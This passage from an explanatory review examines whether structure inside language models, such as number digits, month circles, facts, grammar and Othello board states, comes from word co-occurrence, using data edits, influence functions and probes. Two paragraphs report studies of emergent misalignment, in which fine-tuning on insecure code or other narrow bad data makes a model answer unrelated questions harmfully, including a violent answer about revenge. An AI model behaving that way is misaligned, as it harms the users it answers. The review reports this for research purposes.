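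Unigram replacement is the most destructive of the four edits. It replaces every number in the text with a random draw from all the numbers in the corpus, so "25 dollars for 3 tickets" might become "7 dollars for 410 tickets". Each number stays as common as before, but its context no longer carries any information about it.

Swapping is a milder edit that leaves the words in place and replaces the original numbers with an unbroken run of numbers from other documents. Numbers that tend to follow one another, like 1, 2 and 3 in a list, still do, but they no longer match the words around them.

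Fu and colleagues limited how many numbers could interact without changing the text. They divided it into segments with at most k numbers each, and the model could not attend from one segment to another. They limited context length similarly, by cutting the text into windows of 2 to 64 tokens.

| Training condition | What the model can still learn from | κ for the last digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
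| Unedited | All of the text, in contexts of 1,024 tokens | 85.4 | 86.9% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | Nearby words and a few other numbers | 77.2 | 79.5% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Nearby words and one other number | 53.0 | 57.7% |
| 1 number per segment | Nearby words only | 45.0 | 50.5% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | A few sentences | 72.0 | 74.8% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Short phrases | 51.7 | 56.5% |
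| Windows of 2 tokens | Adjacent pairs of tokens | 40.6 | 46.5% |
| Swapped numbers | The usual order of numbers, without matching words | 28.8 | 35.9% |
| Unigram replacement | How common each number is | Chance | About 10% |

The last digit is therefore readable only because numbers appear in informative contexts. Words supply part of the information, presumably because prices often end in 9 and rough estimates in 0. Other numbers supply more, but neither source alone comes close to the original score.

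A model that sees windows of two tokens can learn only how often one token follows another, yet it scored 40.6. Word2vec scored 29.3 on the same 10 billion tokens, and vectors computed directly from a PMI table scored 27.1. Standard static word vectors evidently don't capture everything that pairwise statistics can support. The experiment doesn't settle what accounts for the rest of the gap up to 85.4, because longer contexts contain both more distant pairs of words and patterns that involve three or more words.

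The probe also did well at telling odd from even numbers (κ = 96.1), but it stayed near chance for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. The near-chance results show that the probe can't extract just any arithmetic property from any set of embeddings.

### Why a Fourier peak is not enough

Other researchers had looked for this structure with Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves. If we list the values of one embedding entry for the numbers 0 to 999, a strong wave with period 10 means the values tend to repeat every ten numbers. Adding up the strength of each wave over all the entries gives a spectrum, and a peak at period 10 looks like evidence that the model has learned about last digits.

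Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, as well as in GloVe and fastText vectors. But the peaks remained after every edit to the training data, including unigram replacement, after which the probe was at chance. They even appear in the raw counts of how often each number occurs in the corpus.

The reason is that a peak reflects only averages. We can sort the numbers into ten classes by last digit and average the embeddings in each class. Fu and colleagues proved that the total power at period 10 and its overtones equals the variance between those averages, multiplied by the number of embeddings. Without that power, the averages would all be the same, so a linear probe needs the peak. But it also needs the classes not to overlap, which depends on how widely the embeddings within each class are spread.

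A one-entry embedding, adapted from their proof, shows this. Each number's value is its last digit plus a weight times the number formed by its other digits. With a weight of 0.001, 437 gets 7 + 0.043 = 7.043 and 447 gets 7.044. All numbers ending in 7 fall between 7 and 7.1, and a linear classifier can separate the ten classes perfectly. With a weight of 20, 437 gets 7 + 860 = 867, 438 gets 868 and 447 gets 887. Numbers ending in 7 are now spread along the line with other numbers between them. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten intervals, one per class, which limits its accuracy to 10.9%. Yet the average for numbers ending in 8 is still exactly 1 higher than the average for numbers ending in 7, so the power at period 10 hasn't changed.

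The same thing happened when Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, on the same text. Its power at period 10 was higher than the transformer's, but the probe was at chance. The spread within each class was so large in some directions that it obscured the differences between the class averages. The spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies. Using 4 layers instead of 12 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ for the last digit to 39.

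The structure a network learns also depends on its architecture and optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The LSTM was trained on the same co-occurrences as the transformer but did not form separable classes. Changing the optimizer lowered the transformer's κ from 85.4 to 72.1. Editing the text can therefore show that a structure depends on a pattern in it, but a different network may not learn that structure even when the pattern is present.

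The structure can also arise without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. Each output token is then the sum of two groups and a possible carry, with anything above 999 wrapping around. Probes on the resulting embeddings recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, nothing wrapped around and the probes stayed near chance. Separable last digits in a model could therefore have come from either word associations or training on arithmetic.

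### Why the months survive deletion

Karkada and colleagues showed, using word vectors instead of a language model, that the circle of months remains after all month–month co-occurrences are deleted. They took the table of M* values for 25,000 words of Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited table. The dot products between the new month vectors came close to the deleted values.

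Their explanation is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. Here it is the time of year. Suppose word i is most common at time tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is positive near the word's peak, negative half a year away and zero on average. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

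P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = 1 + average of g(t − tᵢ) × g(t − tⱼ).

The result depends only on how far apart the two words' peaks are, and this symmetry produces the circle. For example, if g is a cosine wave with a height of 0.8, the ratio is 1 + 0.32 × cos(distance), with a full year counted as 360 degrees. December and January, 30 degrees apart, co-occur 1.28 times as often as chance predicts, and January and July co-occur 0.68 times as often. If "ski" peaks in January, it has the same ratios as January, 1.28 with December and 0.68 with July. Deleting the month-month pairs leaves all the pairs that join a month to another seasonal word.

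The four-season table from the section on word counts shows that those pairs are enough. Give each season a companion word with the same associations, such as "ski" for winter, "blossom" for spring, "beach" for summer and "harvest" for autumn. "Ski" then has an M* of 2 with winter and with itself, 1 with the words for spring and autumn, and 0 with those for summer. Now set all sixteen entries among the seasons to 0. In the original table, one of the two important eigenvectors gave the seasons the values (1, 0, −1, 0). The edited table has an eigenvector with

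seasons (1, 0, −1, 0), companions (1.618, 0, −1.618, 0).

Multiplying winter's row by this list gives 2 × 1.618 = 3.236, because only the companions contribute. Multiplying the row for "ski" gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1.618 = 5.236, which is 3.236 × 1.618. Every value grows by the same factor, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.236. A matching eigenvector contains the values for spring and autumn. The seasons still form a circle with 67% of the original radius. The radius would be 92% of the original with ten companions per season, and 99% with a hundred.

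Real vectors behave similarly because they keep only the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and those involve many words. Pairs of months account for only 144 of the 625 million entries in the table, too few to affect the main seasonal pattern. Karkada and colleagues checked this by computing vectors for only the months and a few helper words, again leaving out the pairs of months. The months came out in the right order with ten seasonal words as helpers but not with the number words "one" to "seventeen", as expected if the helpers work because they are seasonal.

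### Analogies without their examples

The earlier finding that word analogies survive such deletions comes from editing the text itself. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether word2vec needs to see pairs like "Lisbon" and "Portugal" together to complete analogies about capitals. For each of 26 relations, they removed every sentence that contained both members of a known pair and retrained the vectors. In a second version, they replaced each removed sentence with two others, each containing one of the words, so that word frequencies stayed about the same. In a harsher version, they edited sentences containing any two words from the relation, such as two capitals.

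| Training text (2.4 billion tokens of web pages) | Google analogies | BATS analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.9% | 18.3% |
| Sentences with a known pair removed | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Sentences with a known pair replaced | 43.9% | 16.4% |
| Sentences with any two words of the relation removed | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Sentences with any two words of the relation replaced | 42.7% | 16.0% |

Most of the accuracy remained, although some relations lost more. Simply removing the sentences lowered accuracy on capitals of the world from 49.4% to 31.3%, but the right answer often still ranked near the top. For the Spanish counterpart of Canberra, for example, the edited vectors ranked "Madrid" fifth, behind "Barcelona" and "Valencia".

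Chiang and colleagues concluded that sentences containing the related pairs are not the main source of the analogies. Word2vec learns only from co-occurrences, so the rest must come from other co-occurrences, as with "king" and "queen".

If a language model still had a circle of months or a map of cities after retraining without the sentences that mention two months or two cities, that would not be evidence of anything beyond word associations, because other words also carry the seasonal or geographical signal. A conclusive edit would have to remove the signal from all of those words, which would change much of the corpus.

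### Removing facts and grammar from language models

In language models, researchers have mostly measured how such edits affect behaviour rather than internal geometry. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did so for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". They used OLMo 2, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are public. For each group of facts, they went back to the checkpoint from before the model had learned them, edited the next batch of text and repeated that part of the training.

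Replacing the documents that mentioned both words in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", affected 0.5% to 4.7% of each batch. The model then learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either word prevented the model from learning any of the facts, but affected 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

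Neither result isolates the contribution of co-occurrence. After the smaller edit, the model still had what it had learned from earlier batches, which contained the same pairs. It could also have connected Paris with France through other words that appeared with both. The larger edit removed nearly everything the batch contained about Paris, not only its connection with France. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore conclude that co-occurrences in the latest batch help the model learn facts but are not the only cause.

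Training separate models from scratch on a full and a filtered corpus avoids the problem of earlier batches. *Under the Influence* (2026) did this with Wikipedia, among other texts. The corpus contained 3,221 facts from the paper's benchmark whose two entities co-occurred at least ten times, but there were only 261 facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. On some questions, the filtered model was right and the full model wrong. The paper's later analysis therefore used only the facts that the filtering had demonstrably removed. An average over the whole benchmark would have mixed those facts with many that both models got wrong.

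Studies of grammar have found the same redundancy as the studies of months and analogies. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes how to remove direct evidence for a grammatical rule from a 100-million-word corpus. To remove examples of which noun a word like "herself" refers to, the researchers deleted every sentence in which such a word followed at least two nouns or pronouns. This filter was deliberately too broad, but it still removed only 0.067% of sentences. A 2024 study by Patil and colleagues had similarly removed direct evidence for a range of grammatical rules, and its models still learned the rules, usually performing only modestly worse.

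Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the text that made this possible. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed 60,000 sentences that contained no direct examples but had high influence scores, which estimate a sentence's effect on the model. They then retrained the models with the same starting weights and data order as the originals. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of those did less damage than removing the indirect evidence, so the most obvious sentences to delete are not always the ones a model depends on most.

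### Shuffling the whole corpus

Researchers can also destroy a whole class of patterns instead of removing one association. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within every sentence of the training text for RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. This kept each sentence's words together but destroyed their order. After further training on ordinary text for each task, the models still did well on many benchmarks, and some probes for grammar scored surprisingly high. Sinha and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence largely explains why training a model to fill in missing words helps. The further training may have taught the models some word order, but the probe results are a warning that a model can score high for grammar without having learned from grammatical sentences.

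Randomly shuffling words also makes text less predictable, so a model may do worse because the next word is harder to predict, regardless of what word order would have taught it. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) reduces this problem by choosing one random reordering for each sentence length and applying it to all sentences of that length. Every five-word sentence might follow the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, so that "the robot paints the cat" becomes "robot the paints cat the". Because the reordering is consistent, it adds very little randomness to the text. A single setting controls how far the new order departs from the original, from a few local swaps to a complete scramble.

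Shuffling tokens across the whole corpus also destroys co-occurrence, leaving only how common each token is. Comparing the two kinds of shuffle shows how much of a structure depends on order and how much on which tokens appear together. A small experiment in 2026 compared them using tiny transformers trained on sequences from seven domains, including Othello games, Bach's music, street routes and aircraft tracks. To test whether a model tracked an aircraft's phase of flight (climb, cruise or descent), the experimenter transplanted activations from one sequence into another and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The effect was 0.47 for the model trained on real tracks, 0.31 after shuffling within tracks and 0.00 after shuffling across the whole corpus. About two-thirds of the effect therefore remained without any information about order.

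For street routes, a probe for which part of the city a location was in scored 0.51 to 0.55 higher on the trained model than on an untrained network. Shuffling across the corpus reduced that advantage to 0.01. But in the transplant test, most of the effect (0.74 of 0.94) was already present in the embeddings, before any layer had processed the sequence. Much of the kind of map the model had learned was therefore probably a record of which streets appear together.

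### Side effects, cost and scale

Changing a few words per training document leaves the rest of the corpus intact but may have no measurable effect. Removing many documents usually has an effect, but it also changes word frequencies and the mix of topics. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an earlier study that had to discard 30% of its training data to eliminate the co-occurrences for a set of questions.

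Changing an association instead of deleting it can avoid some of this. Nadkarni and colleagues took documents that mentioned stereotypically male or female professions and switched the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. The number of documents stayed the same, and the models became less biased in deciding which profession a pronoun referred to. With this kind of edit, researchers can predict the direction of the change, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to reproduce. For places, they could add "fjord" to some of the sentences about Mombasa and see whether a probe then places the city farther north.

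Variation between training runs also limits what researchers can learn from small edits to the data. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point with the same data, the results varied. They attribute this to tiny differences in how the work is divided among processors. They therefore trained three to five models per condition, which multiplies the compute required.

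Even word vectors take a long time to retrain in large numbers. Chiang and colleagues trained 184 sets, which took about 1,980 hours on a 48-core computer. Language models take far more computation, so experiments that train them from scratch use small ones, such as the 67-million-parameter models of Dai and colleagues. Llama-2-7B, the main model in the comparison with static vectors, has over 20 times as many parameters as the models of Fu and colleagues and was trained on 200 times as much text. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so retraining Llama-2-7B after a single edit would take more than 4,000 times as much computation as retraining one of Fu and colleagues' models.

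Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In the 300-million-parameter transformers, probes could not recover a number's remainder after division by 3 or 7. The same kind of probe reached a κ of 99.8 for division by 3 in Llama-3-8B and 84.4 for division by 7 in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Fu and colleagues edited the training data of only their own small models, so it is unknown whether the structures that encode these remainders in larger models also depend on the contexts in which numbers appear.

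## Tracing a representation to its training data

Retraining a large model after every edit to its corpus is too expensive, so researchers also try to trace structure in existing models back to the training data. One method is to count how often the relevant words appear together in the corpus and check whether the counts predict the structure. Another is influence estimation, which approximates how the structure would change if a particular text had slightly more or less weight in training. Counts predict fairly well which factual relations a model stores in linear form. Researchers have used influence estimates to identify texts that speed up or delay the formation of one kind of attention head, but these estimates have not yet shown whether a model's internal map or timeline comes from word associations.

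### Counting words in the corpus

Reading through trillions of tokens for every word pair would take too long, so corpus search tools build an index first. A common kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the places where "Oslo" begins are next to each other in this list, so the tool can count them by finding the first and last. To count co-occurrences, it checks which documents or passages contain both words.

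A 2025 study used such counts to explain when a factual relation becomes linear inside GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, models with public training data. Take the relation between a country and its capital. Let s be the activation at "France" in a middle layer, and o the late activation from which the model predicts "Paris". The relation is linear if one matrix W and one constant vector b work for every country:

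o ≈ Ws + b.

W comes from averaging the derivatives of o with respect to s over a few example countries. These derivatives describe how o changes when s changes slightly. One test checks whether Ws + b gives the same answer as the full model for other countries. A stricter test, called causality, uses an approximate inverse of W to calculate a change to s that should make the answer "Rome". The researcher makes that change inside the model and checks whether the model answers "Rome".

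Relations whose subjects and objects often co-occurred in the training data did much better on these tests. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred about 1,100 times in GPT-J's corpus. The threshold was about 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Some relations became linear with fewer co-occurrences. The link between co-occurrence counts and linearity also held at earlier stages of training.

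The study then ran the test in reverse, fitting a regression model that used measurements of a relation's linearity to predict how often its terms had appeared in training. The error was low even when the regression was fitted on one language model and tested on another with a different training corpus, so a language model's internal structure can be used to estimate these counts.

This is good evidence that co-occurrence matters, but it doesn't show that the structure consists only of word associations. A model might need a thousand sentences about Paris and France to learn that one is the capital of the other. Linearity also correlated strongly with how accurately the model answered questions about the relation, so the model may simply learn facts about frequent pairs better and then represent them more linearly. Direct co-occurrence doesn't always seem necessary, either. *Under the Influence*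 cites research in which models recalled facts whose two names never appeared together in any matched sentence, perhaps by guessing common answers or generalizing from related facts.

### The influence function

Counting co-occurrences works only if the researcher guesses the right words to count, whereas an influence function can score any training text without such a guess. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

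Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over N training texts, where a text's loss measures how badly the model predicts it. Now give one text z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum, the total gradient must again be zero. The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum, and after a small change Δθ in the weights it is about HΔθ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. This gives

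HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

Any smooth quantity f that depends on the weights then changes by ∇f · Δθ. Per unit of ε, the change is

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the weights would move to predict text z better. H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the corpus. If moving the weights along some direction would worsen the predictions of many other texts, the loss curves steeply there and one text can barely move the weights. The first factor converts the change in the weights into a change in f.

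A model with a single weight θ illustrates how good the approximation is. Its loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)², and its training examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best θ is their average, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on θ is 6. Removing an example means setting ε to −1/N, here −1/5, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1.2. Retraining on the other four examples gives 2.5, a fall of 1.5, so the formula gets the direction right but somewhat underestimates the size of the change.

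### Approximations for large models

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. They have two million entries in total, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the large matrix. EK-FAC refines this method by keeping K-FAC's directions but remeasuring the curvature along each one. The crudest option, often called gradient similarity, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and compares the two gradients directly.

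Researchers still need a gradient for every text they score. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) report in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one question takes about as much compute as pretraining. They therefore scored a sample of five million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They also treated the layers as independent and ignored the attention weights.

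The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum, which is rarely true of language models. Their loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and then the inverse either doesn't exist or gives misleading results. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction. *Under the Influence* notes that such fixes change what the formula estimates, so the estimate no longer matches the effect of removing a text and retraining.

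### From outputs to internal structure

In most applications, f is the model's loss on a particular answer. To trace a representation, researchers instead set f to a measurement of that representation. For a latitude probe with weights w and constant b, f could be the predicted latitude at "Bergen", w · a + b. A text would then have a positive score if giving it more weight in training increased the predicted latitude.

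Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use this approach for directions such as "evil", with f = v · a, where v is the direction and a is the activation on a test text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply it to individual components and limit the calculation to the weights of the component in question:

| Component | Measured quantity f | Weights included |
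|---|---|---|
| Attention head that looks at the previous token | Average attention to the previous token in random sequences | The head's query and key weights |
| Induction head | How much the head raises the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences | All the head's weights |
| Single neuron | Its activation on texts that should trigger it | The neuron's input and output weights |
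| SAE feature | Its activation, or how well it is reconstructed | The feature's encoder and decoder weights |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Researchers train an SAE only after the language model is finished, so it is unclear how much a ranking based on the SAE's weights reveals about the language model's own training. For SAE features, Chen and colleagues report only examples of top-ranked texts.

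Probe directions raise a different problem because the formula keeps v fixed. If removing some texts rotated the model's map without damaging it, the old probe would fail and the texts would look essential, even though a new probe could recover the coordinates just as well. Checking a ranking for a probe therefore requires fitting a new probe after retraining the model.

Kowal and colleagues also simplify the formula to get scores that are faster to compute. The fastest is v · a(z), the activation of the direction on the training text itself, which took 57 seconds for 1,000 texts, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. But this score is high for any text that activates the direction, whether or not the text helped to create it. On one dataset of mathematics solutions with mistakes, it sometimes failed entirely to pick out the harmful examples.

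### Removing and adding the top-ranked texts

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head raises the probability of "B". Chen and colleagues traced such heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored every training sample from the period when the heads formed, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then repeated that part of training with the original settings and data order, either leaving out the top-ranked samples (at most 10% of the total) or adding extra copies of them.

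The predictions were right about the direction of change. Ignoring the top-ranked samples slowed or delayed the formation of induction heads, extra copies made them form sooner, and random samples had almost no effect. But the final scores were similar in every condition, and the heads still developed noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. The model's ability to form induction heads therefore comes from the corpus as a whole, though the top-ranked samples affect how fast they form.

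Many of these texts were repetitive code, XML, LaTeX or database entries, and some were gibberish like "AczgAczgAczg". To check whether repeated short sequences could explain the effect, Chen and colleagues built a comparison set that matched the top-ranked texts in their two- and three-token sequences, entropy and domain. It had a weaker effect than the top-ranked texts. In another test, a language model extracted patterns from the 2,000 top-ranked texts for the smallest Pythia and wrote programs to generate new texts with the same patterns. Adding the new texts raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models.

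The results count against an explanation based on associations between particular words. The test sequences are random, so knowing which words usually appear together doesn't help a head continue them, and the generated texts work because they share a form with the originals. However, induction heads are an easy case, because nobody doubted that copying a random sequence takes more than word associations. A map of cities could come from word associations alone or from something more.

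Kowal and colleagues tested rankings for the "evil" direction on fine-tuning data that causes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Each dataset was half harmful and half benign. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining lowered the model's evil score, as rated by an automated judge. Training only on the top-ranked 10% to 20% could make the model behave worse than training on the full dataset. The rankings predicted behaviour well, but the researchers did not measure whether retraining changed the internal direction.

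An early experiment on image classifiers did measure the representation again. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, ranked training images by their importance to probes for two visual concepts, snakes and sharp transitions from fine detail to smooth areas. They removed up to 10,000 top-ranked images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes, but accuracy didn't change. They concluded that the networks learn these concepts from many images, none of them essential. The test could have missed small effects, since it had only 170 images for snakes and 20 for the other concept, but the result resembles the circle of months, which still appears after every month–month pair is deleted.

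### Which texts would support word associations

If a latitude probe relies on word associations, the training texts that raise its estimate of Bergen's latitude should be ones in which "Bergen" merely appears near words like "fjord", such as menus, lists and shipping notices. Word order and meaning should hardly matter. Influential texts that share a relation or procedure but not the words would be evidence against this explanation. An example would be a passage that works out which of two towns in Chile is farther south, if it improved the probe's predictions for Norway.

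The best-known evidence of this second kind concerns answers, not representations. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although many answers to intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to others with different numbers. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 such questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

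Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't show this correlation, so shared wording can't explain all of it. Ruis and colleagues still attribute some of the correlation to the formatting of the reasoning steps. They also note that the documents that matter most for reasoning may be so rare that their sample missed them.

Results for facts are harder to interpret. *Under the Influence* classified the ten most influential sentences for facts that a small model had learned from Wikipedia. Only 19% contained both names, such as "Paris" and "France", and 66% contained just one. These figures are compatible with co-occurrence. Sentences with both names are so rare that 19% is probably far more than their share of the corpus, and a sentence with only "Paris" can strengthen its association with France through a third word, such as "Seine". Between 4% and 9% stated the same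 relation for a different answer, as in "capital of Germany". These are closer to evidence of a shared relation, but "capital of" also co-occurs with both names.

The method itself can also favour shared words. Kowal and colleagues examined a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer happened to mention identity checks and privacy rules. The most influential groups of training texts concerned topics like legal terms and tax relief when f was the loss on that answer, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when f was the "evil" direction. If a standard influence function picks out texts with the same vocabulary, the choice of f may explain this more than how the model learned.

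Researchers could test word associations more directly by scoring each influential text twice, once as written and once with its words shuffled. The formula can score the shuffled versions because it works for any text, even one that was never in the corpus. If they moved Bergen north just as much as the originals, word associations would be enough to explain the influence. Shuffled text tends to have larger gradients because it is harder to predict, so the scores would need to be normalised first.

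### Noise, timing and closed data

Individual rankings can be badly wrong. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the top document for one mathematical question was unrelated to it. *Under the Influence* used a normalisation that favours very short texts, and 22% of its top sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." It also compared influence functions with BM25, a search method based on matching words. For the rule governing "himself" and "herself", all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the relevant construction, compared with at most 30% for the influence functions. The influence functions did better than BM25 for sentences such as "There are few cars", with up to 86%.

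A ranking for one component can also miss effects elsewhere in the network. Chen and colleagues' formula counts only a text's direct effect on the chosen head, not effects that pass through earlier heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, their edits lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Someone who looked only at that head would overestimate the damage to the model's ability to copy patterns.

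Influence also depends on when researchers measure it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by sampling many slightly different sets of weights around a checkpoint and calculating

influence = −covariance of L(z) and f.

If f tends to be high where the loss on training example z is low, then learning z raises f. This holds even when training hasn't reached a minimum. In a small network that learned about plants and animals, training on "dog" first helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals, but later hurt when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. A score calculated only at the end of training would miss the early benefit, and a total over all of training could cancel it against the later harm.

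In Pythia, the influence of repeated patterns on each other began to grow after 128 training steps and peaked around step 30,000. Lee and colleagues also found, in a small model, that giving such patterns more weight just as the induction heads began to form sped up the heads' formation more than adding the weight earlier. Chen and colleagues found that influential samples taken from different periods of training all worked when inserted into the same window. These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues' result concerns when the model sees a text, while Chen and colleagues' concerns where in the corpus the text came from.

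All of these methods need access to the training data, and checking them by retraining also requires the original settings and data order. Pythia and OLMo provide all of this, but most leading models don't. Ruis and colleagues studied Cohere's models using the company's unpublished corpus, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same data. For closed models, the regression that predicts word frequencies from linear structure can roughly estimate the missing counts, but outsiders can't check the estimate against the corpus.

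## Representations that word counts do not explain

Pair counts record which words appear together, but not how word order or a third word changes their meaning, so they do not capture properties that depend on either. The clearest example comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Its activations encode the state of the board, which cannot be reconstructed from pair counts. Truth also depends on more than word pairs, but a different regularity in text may explain why language models represent it.

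### A board that depends on the order of moves

Kenneth Li's parable of the crow describes a real experiment from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The paper trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5, C4, E3", and the network learned only to predict the next square. It received no information about the board or the rules.

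In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times after it is placed.

At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has D5 and E4. Each player makes the same moves in both of the short games below, but White's two moves are in the opposite order.

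| | Black | White | Black | White | Colour of D5 | Can Black play D6 next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | C5 | C4 | E3 | C6 | Black | No |
| Game 2 | C5 | C6 | E3 | C4 | White | Yes |

Black's first move turns D5 black in both games. In game 1, Black has captured E4 by the time White plays C6, so D5 stays black. In game 2, E4 is still white when White plays C6, so D5 is trapped between two white discs and turns white. The two games contain the same moves, so their co-occurrence counts and average static move vectors are identical. But a network that always plays legally has to distinguish the games, because Black can play D6 only in game 2.

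Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on the usual test games was only 0.02%.

### From black and white to mine and theirs

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across the network's layers. The championship network had the same architecture but learned from about 110,000 games between human players.

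| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The more powerful probe did much better on the trained networks. Its extra power alone can't explain this, since it barely beat the linear probe on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

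*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and p is 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, then a disc's colour is m × p, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add m and p with any weights, but it cannot multiply them, so it fails to recover the colour even if the activations contain both numbers. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. They also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and therefore to one player's moves.

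An untrained network is a weak baseline here, because a simple summary of the moves is enough to predict much of the board. Garg gave a classifier the position of each square, whether it had been played, by which player and how long ago. These inputs describe the board as if no disc ever changed colour. With the "mine" and "theirs" labels, the classifier was right about 81% of squares, compared with 99% for a linear probe on Othello-GPT. With the original colour labels, the classifier scored 80% and the linear probe 74%. The linear probes trained on colour labels therefore gave no evidence that the network tracks captures, whereas those trained on "mine" and "theirs" gave strong evidence.

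### Changing the board inside the network

A probe might read the board from activations that the network never uses to choose a move. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output gave a different colour for one square. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted wrong and missing moves. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 before the activations were changed to 0.12 afterwards.

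The edit worked better, with 0.06 errors, on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so it cannot have memorised which moves follow them. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by just adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction made the network treat an occupied square as free, with 0.02 errors.

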